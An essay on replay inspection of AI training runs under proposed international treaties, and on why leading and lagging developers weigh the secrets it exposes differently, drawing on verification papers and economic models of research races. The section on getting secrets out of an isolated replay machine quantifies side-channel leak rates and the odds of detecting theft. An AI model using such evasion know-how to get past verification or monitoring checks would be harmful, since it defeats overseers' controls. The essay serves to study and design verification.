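# Why leading and lagging AI developers value secrecy differently when training runs are inspected by replay

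## What a replay inspection is and which secrets it touches

A replay inspection is a check on how a company or a state trained an AI model. The developer declares a training run and deposits cryptographic fingerprints of the run's records. Later, an inspector picks short stretches of the run at random, re-executes them and compares the results with those records. Researchers have proposed the method for treaties that would limit AI development, where it would serve the same purpose as visits to enrichment plants and missile bases in nuclear arms control. No state has yet inspected another's training run by replay, so the evidence on the method is limited to designs and tests on small models.

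Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers, its weights, in many small steps, each computed from a batch of data. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. An observer outside the building learns little, because permitted and forbidden runs need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Checking compliance with a rule about training therefore requires some access to the inside, which rivals dislike granting. The defence magazine War on the Rocks describes the same difficulty in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, when inspections offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage. A more specific argument about AI is that replay hurts the leading developer more than the developers behind it, who can learn from what they see, and that this difference determines who accepts inspection.

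### From declaration to verdict

The treaty version of the idea comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which adapts proof-of-learning, a 2021 protocol that lets a developer show that it trained a model itself. Shavit calls the inspected party the prover and the party demanding evidence the verifier. The prover keeps a training transcript containing the code and settings of the run, the data batches in the order they were used, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. A segment is the part of the run between two consecutive saved copies.

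A developer that has declared such a run first commits to the transcript. It puts each part through a hash function, which returns a short fingerprint, and sends the verifier only the fingerprints. In practice, nobody can recover the data from a fingerprint or later swap in different data without changing the fingerprint. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) built a working version for scientists who check each other's models. For every segment, their trainer records the full starting state, the list of batches and the final weights. It then combines all the segments from one pass through the data into a single published fingerprint.

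The verifier draws the segments to be checked only after the commitment is public. Nguyen and colleagues base the draw on random numbers that do not exist until then, such as the hash of the next block on a shared ledger, so a cheating developer cannot know in advance which segments to compute honestly.

Re-execution is the simple part. A machine loads the saved state and the committed batches, then performs the same few training steps. In Shavit's notation, a segment starts from weights W_i and runs for k steps. The recorded final weights are W_{i+k}, and the replay produces W′_{i+k}. The segment passes if the distance ‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ is smaller than a tolerance ε. The tolerance is necessary because chips round their results, so small differences in the order of additions change the last digits. The discrepancy stays small over a short segment, but over a whole run it grows until two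 faithful repetitions no longer agree. Inspectors replay segments for this reason and because repeating the full run would use as much computing as the original.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya prefers an exact match between record and replay because a cheat can hide information in any mismatch that is allowed. An exact match requires the prover to disclose details that would interest a rival company's engineers, since the prover must log everything that affects rounding: the model of chip, the weights in their precise number format, the way the work was split among chips, the software versions and any custom chip code, and the batch size.

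A matching segment shows that the record is true. To check whether the run also obeyed the rules, the verifier runs agreed programs over the record, which might add up the total computation, search the training data for cyberattack code or test the finished model on a benchmark. In Shavit's design the only output is "passed" or "failed", but the prover still reveals slightly more than the verdict. It may have to state how far the weights moved between saved copies so that the verifier can choose which segments to check, and a sequence of hashes with one entry per data point reveals the number of data points.

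Replay can check only declared runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task with its own tools. Shavit proposes that chips log, at random moments, fingerprints of the weights they hold. Cankaya relies on taps that hash the traffic in and out of a group of servers, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such taps at the scale of a whole data centre. Both methods give the verifier independent records that must match the declared runs.

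The method is still immature. Nguyen and colleagues tested their version on models of 100,000 to 500,000 weights and assumed that the verifier follows the protocol, leaving dishonest verifiers to future work. Other researchers had already shown that a cheater can forge proof-of-learning records with less computation than honest training takes, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an open research problem. Some treaty designs also leave replay out. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, three would re-run declared workloads.

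### Whose hardware runs the replay

The replay machine has to handle the prover's code, data and weights, so it matters a great deal who controls it. Shavit proposed a cluster that both sides trust, with no network connections and no permanent storage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order", and Cankaya advises the field to stop trying to build advanced chips that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms controllers spent three decades on jointly trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. If Cankaya is right, either only one side will trust each replay machine, or cryptography will have to replace the machine.

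When the replay runs on hardware the verifier trusts, the verifier can be sure which program ran, because its own machine ran it, and can read that program to judge whether it broke a rule. This access also exposes the method. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that a customer has paid a contractor to do, explicitly allows this exposure and gives the auditor the disclosed state of the selected intervals. Rival states would want the machine isolated. Cankaya proposes putting it in the prover's building, behind an air gap, next to equivalent machines that belong to the prover and a third party. All the machines receive the same inputs, and a verdict leaves only if they agree. The prover retransmits the outgoing signal so that its timing or light cannot carry a hidden message.

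The verifier's staff then see only a verdict, but the verifier's machine has had access to everything. The prover's protection depends on how well that machine is isolated, and Cankaya writes that even a leak of a few bits could matter. A machine could leak one bit through a deliberate failure. Small leaks threaten methods more than weights, because a large model fills terabytes, whereas the fact that a certain training trick works may fit in a sentence.

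If the program runs only on **hardware the prover trusts** not to leak it, the verifier sees just commitments and outward properties, such as how much data entered and left each piece of work and how much computation happened in between. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, builds a test on such properties. It argues that answering users' questions splits naturally into small separate jobs, while a frontier training run cannot be split this way. A verifier could therefore confirm that a data centre hosted no such run without learning what the centre did instead. This protection limits what the verifier can check. The test suits a treaty that forbids large training runs, but is of little help with one that permits them on condition that, say, the data contain no weapons research.

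A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for training. It conceals the examples, the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the optimiser's internal state, and it reveals fingerprints, budgets and whether the run satisfied the policy. The legal-affairs site Lawfare suggests that such tools could let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets.

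The familiar objection is that proofs take too much computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, judge that proving the whole training process is impractical for this reason for models of the kind behind today's chatbots, and they certify properties of the finished model instead. One system surveyed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) needs up to 15 minutes on a data-centre chip to prove that a model of 13 billion weights processed about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) once, and a single training step involves far more computation than that. Sampling weakens the objection because the verifier can ask for proofs at a few random points, and Cankaya thinks that existing techniques may already suffice for some purposes when proofs are sampled this way.

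Another weakness of zero-knowledge proofs of training matters more to the disagreement between leading and lagging developers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) observes that these proofs do not conceal the training process, because the public statement being proved includes it. The data and weights stay hidden, but the training recipe is exposed, so Lawfare's optimism is premature on the point a leading developer would care about. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné, Nguyen and Wang propose to close this gap with a private training specification that also hides the model's architecture. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029.

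### Three kinds of secret

Baker and colleagues define confidentiality by the objects it protects, chiefly models, data and code. That list suits security engineering, but predicting who will refuse an inspection also requires knowing what a rival could do with the information. On that basis, the contents of a training record fall into three groups.

A *know-how secret* helps a rival build better AI. One example is the mixture of sources in the data batches. A competitor who learned what share of the training text was code, and when in the run that share changed, could try the same recipe. The weights also count, although a rival who obtained them could run the model without learning how to make one.

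A *vulnerability secret* is information that would help a rival coerce, attack or outbid its owner. The log of how a run was split among chips shows roughly how many chips the developer could gather for the run. If the number is small, an opponent learns how little pressure the developer could withstand and how easily a richer rival could outspend it.

A *compliance secret* is information that would show its owner broke a rule, a contract or an export control. For example, the same log records the chip model, which the developer may have had no legal way to buy.

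These groups classify uses of information, so one line of a log can belong to all of them. The way a run was split among chips is an engineering achievement, a measure of strength and possibly evidence of smuggling, depending on who reads it. Breaches of the rule under inspection also have to be distinguished from breaches of other rules. If a treaty caps the size of training runs, a replay that exposes an oversized run has served its purpose, but exposing unlicensed books in the training data imposes a *disclosure cost* on the developer. A disclosure cost is whatever a party expects to lose because an inspection reveals more than whether that party complied.

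### The argument in four steps

The *leader* is the developer or state ahead in AI capability, and a *follower* is one behind it. The *lead* is the time the follower would need, at its present pace, to reach what the leader can do today. The definition specifies the present pace because disclosure can shorten the lead by speeding up the follower. If a follower is nine months behind and an inspection reveals a method that saves it three months of work, the lead falls to six months. If the follower had already found the method itself, the lead stays at nine months, however closely the leader guarded the secret.

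With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A replay reveals know-how that a rival can use.
2. More of this know-how flows from the leader to the follower than from the follower to the leader.
3. What the leader loses in this way outweighs what it gains from inspection.
4. Leaders therefore refuse replay inspection where followers accept it.

Whether a replay reveals usable know-how depends on the hardware and cryptography. It plainly does when an auditor reads the disclosed state, but it would reveal almost none under the private specification that Peigné and colleagues hope to build. The claim that more know-how flows from leader to follower than the other way also assumes that the verifier is the follower or passes what it learns to the follower. This assumption would fail if the verifier were an international inspectorate that kept its findings to itself.

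The leader may accept inspections even if more secrets flow from it to the follower than the other way. A treaty with inspections also benefits the leader, above all by assuring it that the follower is not secretly breaking the same rule, so the leader may still be better off with the treaty than without one. Evidence of leakage alone therefore cannot show that the leader would refuse, which is why the argument needs its third step.

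The conclusion also isn't fully supported by the steps before it. Those steps concern only know-how, and they give leaders a reason to refuse but followers no reason to accept except the hope of learning something. A follower with little know-how worth stealing may still have too few chips, or chips it should not own, and a replay log would record both.

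## Why the same disclosure costs the leader more

Suppose a treaty applies identical replay inspections to a leader and a follower, with the same number of sampled segments and the same rules on what inspectors may see. Let d_L be how much an inspection of the leader raises the follower's capability, and d_F how much an inspection of the follower raises the leader's. The second step of the argument is that d_L is larger than d_F. This step concerns only knowledge and could be true even if neither side minded the disclosure. The third step, which concerns payoffs, is that the leader's loss from disclosure, C_L, is larger than its gain from the restraint that inspection makes enforceable, B_L.

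The same intuition usually supports both steps. Crescenzi, Dyevre and Neffke (2020), who study the foreign laboratories of multinational companies, write that technologically advanced firms have much to lose and little to gain when knowledge spills over to firms nearby. "Much to lose" can mean several things. There may be a *knowledge gap*, where the leader has more to teach the follower than to learn from it. The leader may have *larger stakes*, because it earns more or holds more power, so the same proportional loss is larger in absolute terms. Or there may be a *premium for coming first*, so that slightly narrowing the lead puts a very large reward in doubt. Only the knowledge gap is relevant to the second step. The other two are relevant to the third, and they do not always make the leader more reluctant than the follower.

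### A one-way leak in numbers

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop. If capability runs too far ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit per unit of time is

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress helps it, and β how much its rival's progress hurts it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α > β > 0, so a firm's own progress matters more to it than its rival's.

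With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a leader at capability 2 earns exp(2 − 0.5) = 4.48 and a follower at capability 1 earns exp(1 − 1) = 1. These values are illustrative and do not come from Fudenberg and Koh, whose model has no leaks of know-how. If the follower learns enough from an inspection of the leader to raise its capability by 0.5, the leader's profit falls by 22%, to exp(2 − 0.75) = 3.49, and the follower's rises by 65%. The leader learns less from an inspection of the follower. If that raises the leader's capability by 0.1, the follower's profit falls by 5%.

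| Situation | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 4.48 | 1.00 |
| Leader inspected, follower gains 0.5 | 3.49 (−22%) | 1.65 (+65%) |
| Follower inspected, leader gains 0.1 | 4.95 (+11%) | 0.95 (−5%) |
| Follower inspected, leader gains 0.5 | 7.39 (+65%) | 0.78 (−22%) |

The last row shows a leak from the follower to the leader that is as large as the leader's leak. It reduces the follower's profit by 22%, the same percentage the leader lost. In this formula, a leak of size d multiplies its owner's profit by exp(−βd) whatever the two capabilities are, so being ahead does not by itself make a party more sensitive to a leak. The difference between 22% and 5% arises entirely because the leader has more to teach its rival.

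The leader has more at stake than the follower only in absolute terms. The equal leak of 0.5 costs the leader 0.99 and the follower 0.22, but a disaster that ended all profits would also cost the leader about four and a half times as much as the follower. If the purpose of restraint is to protect what each party already earns, the leader's benefit therefore grows in proportion to its cost, and the size of its profits does not affect whether it should refuse. The absolute amounts do matter if the parties can pay each other. The follower gains 0.65 from the leak and the leader loses 0.99, so the follower could not fully compensate the leader from its gain.

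The formula exp(αA − βB) includes no extra reward for coming first, so that premium needs a different formula. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), uses as its leading example a contest in which two firms divide a prize according to their capabilities. A simple contest of this kind gives the leader the share e^A / (e^A + e^B). At capabilities 2 and 1, the leader gets 73% of the prize and the follower 27%. If a leak from the leader raises the follower's capability by 0.5, the leader's share falls to 62%, a loss of 11 percentage points. If a leak from the follower raises the leader's capability by the same amount, the follower's share falls to 18%, a loss of 9 points.

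If the contest becomes steeper, so that a small advantage wins nearly everything, the gap widens between the share of the prize the leader loses from a leak and the share the follower loses from an equal one. With both capabilities multiplied by three in the formula, the leader starts with 95% of the prize. A leak of 0.5 then lowers the leader's share by 14 percentage points but would lower the follower's by only 4, because the follower had little chance of winning to begin with.

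The follower loses more as a proportion of what it had. Its loss of 4 points is more than three quarters of what it had, whereas the leader's loss of 14 points is about a seventh. Whether the absolute or proportional loss matters depends on what restraint protects. If restraint spares both sides the same fixed harm, such as an accident that would hurt both populations alike, each side weighs its lost points against the same benefit, and the leader is more reluctant. If restraint protects each side's expected winnings, the follower has more reason to refuse. A winner-takes-all race therefore supports the third step only with a further assumption about the danger the treaty is meant to avert.

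### Disclosure in research races

Economists have studied for decades when a firm in a research race reveals interim results, and Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, describes the knowledge gap especially simply. The leader, which has finished the first stage of research before its rival, holds a result of quality x_a, and the follower will obtain one of quality x_b. If the leader discloses, the follower's result becomes

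max{x_b, x_b + s(x_a − x_b)},

where s, between 0 and 1, is the part of the difference that disclosure closes. With s = 0.5, a follower at 0.4 facing a leader at 0.8 moves up to 0.6. A follower whose own work turned out at 0.9 learns nothing, although it finished later. The leak is therefore larger the further behind the follower is. If the same rule governed disclosure by the weaker party, the stronger one would learn nothing at all.

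This result is an extreme case of the second step because the formula ranks all knowledge on a single scale. In practice, each developer can be ahead in something. A leader that is stronger overall could still learn from a follower with better data for one language, say. The second step requires only that the flows of knowledge be unequal, which means the leader's advantages must be more numerous or more useful than the follower's.

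Gill finds that leaders become more secretive as s rises, but sometimes disclose voluntarily. Disclosure shows the follower that the leader is committed to the project, and the follower may then give up. When competition is weak and development costs are moderate, the leader publishes promising results but keeps the best ones secret, because those would help the rival too much. Replay inspection removes this choice because segments are drawn at random, so the leader cannot select work that would impress the rival without helping it. A state that regards AI as vital to its security is also unlikely to leave the race because its rival looks determined.

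Other models of voluntary disclosure also rely on rewards that an inspected developer would not receive. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a first stage that may turn out to be impossible. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a reward for the invention, but its rival can then start the second stage at once. Firms that succeed early disclose, while those that succeed later keep quiet in the hope that the rival will soon quit, as firms do after long enough without a solution. A replay inspection releases the solution without the reward that motivates early disclosure, and the firm still loses its head start.

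Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model a race for a single prize in which one firm may privately discover a faster technology. Suppose the new technology doubles the rate at which a firm can finish. A firm that has it alone wins two races in three, but only one in two if its rival has it too. In the model, the discoverer can patent the technology and license it for a fee, and does so when the prize is moderate. It conceals the discovery when the prize is very large and the law also protects firms that were already using an invention in secret. This supports the idea that developers have more reason for secrecy when coming first is worth much more than coming second. The model also shows that firms' willingness to share depends heavily on being paid, and an inspection treaty would have to provide that payment separately.

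### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has measured leaks between AI developers under inspection, so the nearest evidence on the second step comes from ordinary firms. In *Spillover Asymmetry and Why It Matters*, Knott, Posen and Wu (2009) studied innovations that raised efficiency in 50 banking markets. Their results fit a model in which the pool of useful outside knowledge differs from firm to firm, and did not fit one in which all firms share a common pool of equal value to each. Many economic models assume a common pool, which would make the second step fail because leader and follower would gain equally from a leak. Banking is far from AI training, and the study does not show how large the asymmetry would be among AI developers, but it is evidence against treating leaked knowledge as equally valuable to everyone.

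Firms also behave as if knowledge leaked mainly from more advanced firms to less advanced ones. In *Location Strategies and Knowledge Spillovers*, Alcácer and Chung (2007) studied where companies new to the United States set up between 1985 and 1994. Less advanced companies favoured places where industrial firms were innovating. Advanced companies went to places with strong academic research and avoided industrial clusters, apparently to keep their distance from competitors. This evidence is more relevant to inspection than productivity data are, because the advanced firms gave up opportunities to learn in order to leak less. However, they could make that choice on their own, and staying away did not mean giving up a treaty.

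The difference between d_L and d_F may be smaller than the knowledge gap suggests. Salomon and Jin (2010), in *Do leading or lagging firms learn more from exporting?*, followed 1,744 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 1997. Both technological leaders and laggards applied for more patents after they began exporting, but the leaders applied for more than the laggards did, even though the laggards had more to catch up on. One explanation is that strong firms are better at turning what they learn into inventions. If the same holds for AI, a leader might make more of a small hint from a follower than the follower makes of a detailed record from the leader. The comparison is limited, though, because even Spain's leading firms may have had much to learn from foreign markets, while an AI leader has less to learn from inspecting a follower.

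The direction of leaks can also affect who leads. In *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures*, Amir and Wooders analyse two identical firms in a market where knowledge can flow only from the firm that does more research to the one that does less. In equilibrium the firms always choose different amounts of research, so one becomes the innovator and the other the imitator. An inspection regime with a steady one-way leak could have a similar effect. The follower would have less reason to fund its own research, and the leader would have less reason to extend its lead with research it could not keep to itself.

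### Shared progress and changing places

The third step assumes that the leader minds the follower's progress, and β in Fudenberg and Koh's formula represents how much. If β is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the leader loses 5% instead of 22% from the same leak of 0.5. If β were negative, because the leader bought the follower's products or wanted its medical discoveries, the leader would gain from the leak. The follower would still learn more, so the second step would hold, but the third would fail.

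The leader still loses from a leak that raises only the follower's capability, even though both parties in the example care about absolute progress to some extent. Because α is larger than β, a rise of 0.5 in both capabilities would increase both profits by 28%. But the leak brings the leader no progress of its own, and the leader would have to raise its capability by 0.25 to get back to its old profit.

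Models of races between AI developers often use *enmity* to measure how much a developer minds a rival winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes this measure from an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Enmity runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.4 a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Between close allies it may be near 0, and the leading developer might then lose little by letting the other inspect it. Between hostile states it may be high enough for a modest leak to matter. The argument about leaders and followers is therefore strongest for hostile rivals, which also most need verification.

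Secrecy is more valuable to a leader that expects to be overtaken. Suppose the leader stands at 2 and advances by 0.4 a year, while the follower stands at 1 and advances by 0.8. The follower will draw level in two and a half years. A leak that moves the follower up by 0.5 on the first day halves that to fifteen months. If the race ends within those two and a half years, the leak could make the leader lose it.

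Without such a line, the same prospect can make inspection attractive. Under a five-year treaty, today's leader would spend half the period or more as the follower, and during that time it would learn more from inspections than the other side. A treaty that slowed both sides equally would also let it stay in front for longer. A follower that expects to overtake has reason to refuse, because it would open its future advantages to inspection and take longer to reach first place. Acceptance therefore depends on the order the parties expect over the life of the treaty, which may differ from the order on the day they sign. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not cover this case, because both firms have the same top speed and a follower can never pass a leader that keeps racing.

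### When a party accepts

For each party, inspection is worth accepting if the benefit of mutual restraint exceeds the disclosure cost:

B > C.

The same condition applies to leader and follower, but the quantities in it differ. B is the difference between a world where both sides hold back and one where neither does, assuming that holding back is possible only with inspection. C covers all secrets, not only know-how.

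Coe and Vaynman (2020) reach a similar condition for weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their account, monitoring must reveal enough about a state's arming to show that it complies, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both, and they regard this as the main reason that states so seldom limit their arms. The secrets in their theory are chiefly military weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, but a leak of training methods raises C in the same way.

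The size of B depends largely on how dangerous the race is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from further development, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Both firms could still gain from a stop enforced by inspection, because in the simple contest for shares of a prize, equal advances add risk without changing the shares. When the risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops too. They quote two heads of leading AI companies who seemed to take the second view in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Conference remarks are weak evidence of what a company would sign, but they suggest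 that some leaders see B as positive.

The earlier example can show where the two conditions differ. Suppose a treaty holds both firms to half of their top speed. Safety research advances at that same speed, so they run no risk. Without the treaty, both race and face a constant chance λ of disaster per unit of time. With a discount rate of 1, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* implies that steady restraint is worth 1/0.75 times a firm's current profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.5 + λ) times. These multiples are the same for leader and follower as long as the gap between them stays constant.

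If inspection revealed nothing, both firms would prefer the treaty whenever λ exceeded 0.25. The follower's leak of 0.1 raises its threshold to 0.29, and the leader's leak of 0.5 raises its threshold to 0.46. Below 0.29 both refuse. Between the two thresholds the follower accepts and the leader refuses, as the argument predicts. Above 0.46 both accept, because the leader is sufficiently afraid of the race to accept inspection despite losing more. Unequal leaks therefore decide the outcome only in the middle range of danger. The calculation ignores what each firm would learn from the other, which would lower the leader's threshold somewhat.

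The assumption of a constant gap favours the leader. In the cooperative equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader slows down while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up, and then both keep to the safe pace. With a gap of 1 and the leader at half speed, catching up takes two units of time, and a leak that closes half the gap shortens this to one. The leak then costs the leader only the profits from one unit of time ahead. But under this arrangement the leader has to give up its lead even without a leak. When safety research is far behind, the leader in their model prefers to keep racing and accept the danger.

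The benefits are also unequal for a reason unrelated to secrets. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the risk depends only on the more capable firm, so the follower needs the leader's restraint from the start. A leader with a long lead can reduce the danger by slowing down on its own, and it needs proof of the follower's restraint only as the follower gets close. Until then, the leader's benefit, B_L, may be so small that even a modest loss from disclosure outweighs it.

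A leader may also believe that continuing would give it a lasting monopoly. As War on the Rocks points out, some strategic weapons agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability, and a race for lasting dominance may offer no comparable basis for restraint. If a leader is confident of winning and discounts the danger, B_L is negative, and it would refuse even an inspection that revealed nothing.

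## How much a follower could use of what it saw

The argument that inspection favours followers depends on replays revealing know-how that a rival can use. A disclosed secret hurts the leader only if it leaves the inspection site, the follower can use it to build a better model, and the follower would not soon have learned it anyway.

### Getting out

Even when isolated, the verifier's replay machine might leak information through heat, sound or the timing of its messages. In separate work, Cankaya estimates that physical isolation can limit these side channels to kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 8 × 10¹² bits and would take about 250 years to leak at one kilobit per second. The table compares this with the times for smaller secrets, whose sizes are illustrative.

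| Secret | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | about 250 years |
| The same weights, compressed sixteenfold | 63 gigabytes | about 16 years |
| Training code | 10 megabytes | 22 hours |
| A 100-page technical report | 300 kilobytes | 40 minutes |
| A training method in a few sentences | 500 bytes | 4 seconds |

Isolation of this quality therefore protects weights but does almost nothing to protect methods. Researchers have already compressed weights sixteenfold with little loss of ability, but even after a hundredfold reduction, a thief would need two and a half years to extract the model, which would be outdated by then. To keep a few sentences from leaking within a year, the prover would have to hold the channel to about 11 bits a day, roughly one eight-millionth of a kilobit per second. A rival whose engineers have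 narrowed the explanations for the leader's success to 16 needs only four bits to identify the right one.

The risk of discovery also protects large secrets better than small ones. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a verifier state and its companies work together to steal weights, code and data. Their hardware would have to send the material over a fibre link that the prover also monitors, through a side channel across the site's boundary, or with the help of a corrupt inspector or guard. If each hidden message carried a 1% risk of discovery, the prover would have a 98% chance of noticing a theft that took 400 messages, but only a 4% chance of noticing one that took four.

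The official procedure can also leak information. A replay may not match the record because of a faulty chip or fraud, and Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how the prover will disclose more, step by step, until they know the cause. A verifier that could cause mismatches would then learn more than whether the replay matched. False alarms are hard to produce if machines from several parties must agree, but real faults would still require the prover to disclose more.

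The available estimates of how much methods leak overall are guesses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published some in July 2026 with its plan for an AI agreement between the United States and China. It expects about 67% of algorithmic progress to leak if developers publish nearly all their research and seal only the weights, some data and some settings. The estimate falls to 47% if the work happens inside guarded sites with auditors from both countries, and only redacted reports, finished models and researchers may leave. It falls to 14% if researchers and auditors must stay on site and cannot communicate with the outside.

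The group reasons that people can memorise an improvement to a model's architecture and take it home, but not a huge dataset. This would explain why a third of progress stays secret even under near-total publication. It would also explain why confining people makes more difference (33 points) than moving from publication to guarded sites (20 points).

These figures are weak evidence. The group calls them very rough, says it has no security expertise and invites experts to improve on them. It also doesn't say over what period the leaks would happen, though it would hurt a leader far more to lose 47% of its methods within a month than over five years. The schemes are also for whole research sites, and less should leak from replay machines that report only a verdict.

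The figures also lack a baseline, and this gap matters more for estimating how much secrecy a developer loses to inspection. None of them describes a developer without inspectors, where methods would still leak as researchers changed jobs and talked to friends. If 40% of a leader's methods leaked in an ordinary year and 47% leaked with auditors on site, inspection would account for only seven percentage points.

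### Putting a method to use

A rival that obtains a method still has to make it work. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title phrase for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so firms acquire it as a by-product of their own research. An experienced rival would notice the one unusual choice among the hundreds of settings in a replay log, while a company that had never trained a large model would not know which ones mattered.

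Some skill never gets written down. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories that tried to copy a new type of gas laser and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built the laser. Training models also takes unwritten skill. A log might show that engineers went back to an earlier saved state after the model's errors suddenly rose, but not how they knew which state to choose. It also leaves out the failed experiments, from which the follower could have learned what not to try.

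Still, tacit skill probably protects an AI developer less than it protected the laser builders. A scientist whose laser did not work could not easily tell which part was at fault, whereas a follower with a full replay log could compare its copy with the record after every few steps. Hardware differences are harder to overcome. Code optimized for one maker's chips may need rewriting for another's, and Chinese developers increasingly have to work with domestic chips.

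AI systems can do some of that rewriting. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own AI research. A follower with a capable model can use it to explain an unfamiliar log and write the missing code, so inexperience is less of a barrier than it was when Cohen and Levinthal wrote.

The follower also needs computing power. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute", and argues that a developer short of chips cannot make up for the shortage through innovation. The company competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The two parts of its description, "function" and "multiplier", have different consequences for a leak.

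Developers find improvements by running experiments, which take computing power. Suppose a leader tests 200 mixtures of training data on small models and a follower has enough computing power to test only 20. One line of a replay log gives the follower the best mixture from a search it could not have run itself. On this account, a shortage of chips makes leaked know-how *more* valuable to the follower.

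Improvements effectively multiply the computing power a developer has. If a method halves the computation needed for a given result, a leader with ten units of computing power can do what used to take twenty, and a follower with one unit can do what used to take two. The leader gains ten times as much in absolute terms, but model performance tends to rise steadily with each doubling of computation, and both developers have gained one doubling. A follower with few chips therefore saves about as much time as one with many, unless the method works better at large scale.

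Some of the most important methods help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) re-examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale tests and published figures for other innovations explained a factor of less than 100. Including gains that grow with scale raised this to almost 7,000. Most of that came from the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many other innovations depended little on scale. A follower short of chips would therefore gain less from the next invention like the transformer, but would get nearly the full benefit of many ordinary refinements.

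Chinese developers are short of chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Those figures understate what Chinese developers can use, because they also smuggle in American chips and rent data centres abroad, according to Anthropic.

They have nevertheless reached high scores with little computation. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and the two scores' margins of error overlap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation to train, but labels that figure speculative.

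If Moonshot achieved this through its own good methods, it already knew much of what it would have learned from a replay of GPT-5's training, and OpenAI would have lost little by the disclosure. But Moonshot may have relied on distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs. A developer can acquire abilities this way without learning how the rival produced them, and it could then learn a lot from a replay log. Benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations, so a follower whose model is nearly as capable may still know much less about how to train one.

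### What the follower would have had anyway

The measured gap between developers gives a first idea of how soon a follower would find a method unaided. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each open-weight model, which anyone can download, and looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before.

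Other measures give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* on hacking task results from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Measure | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
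| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight models, on average | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models, on average | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
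| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Clark, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |

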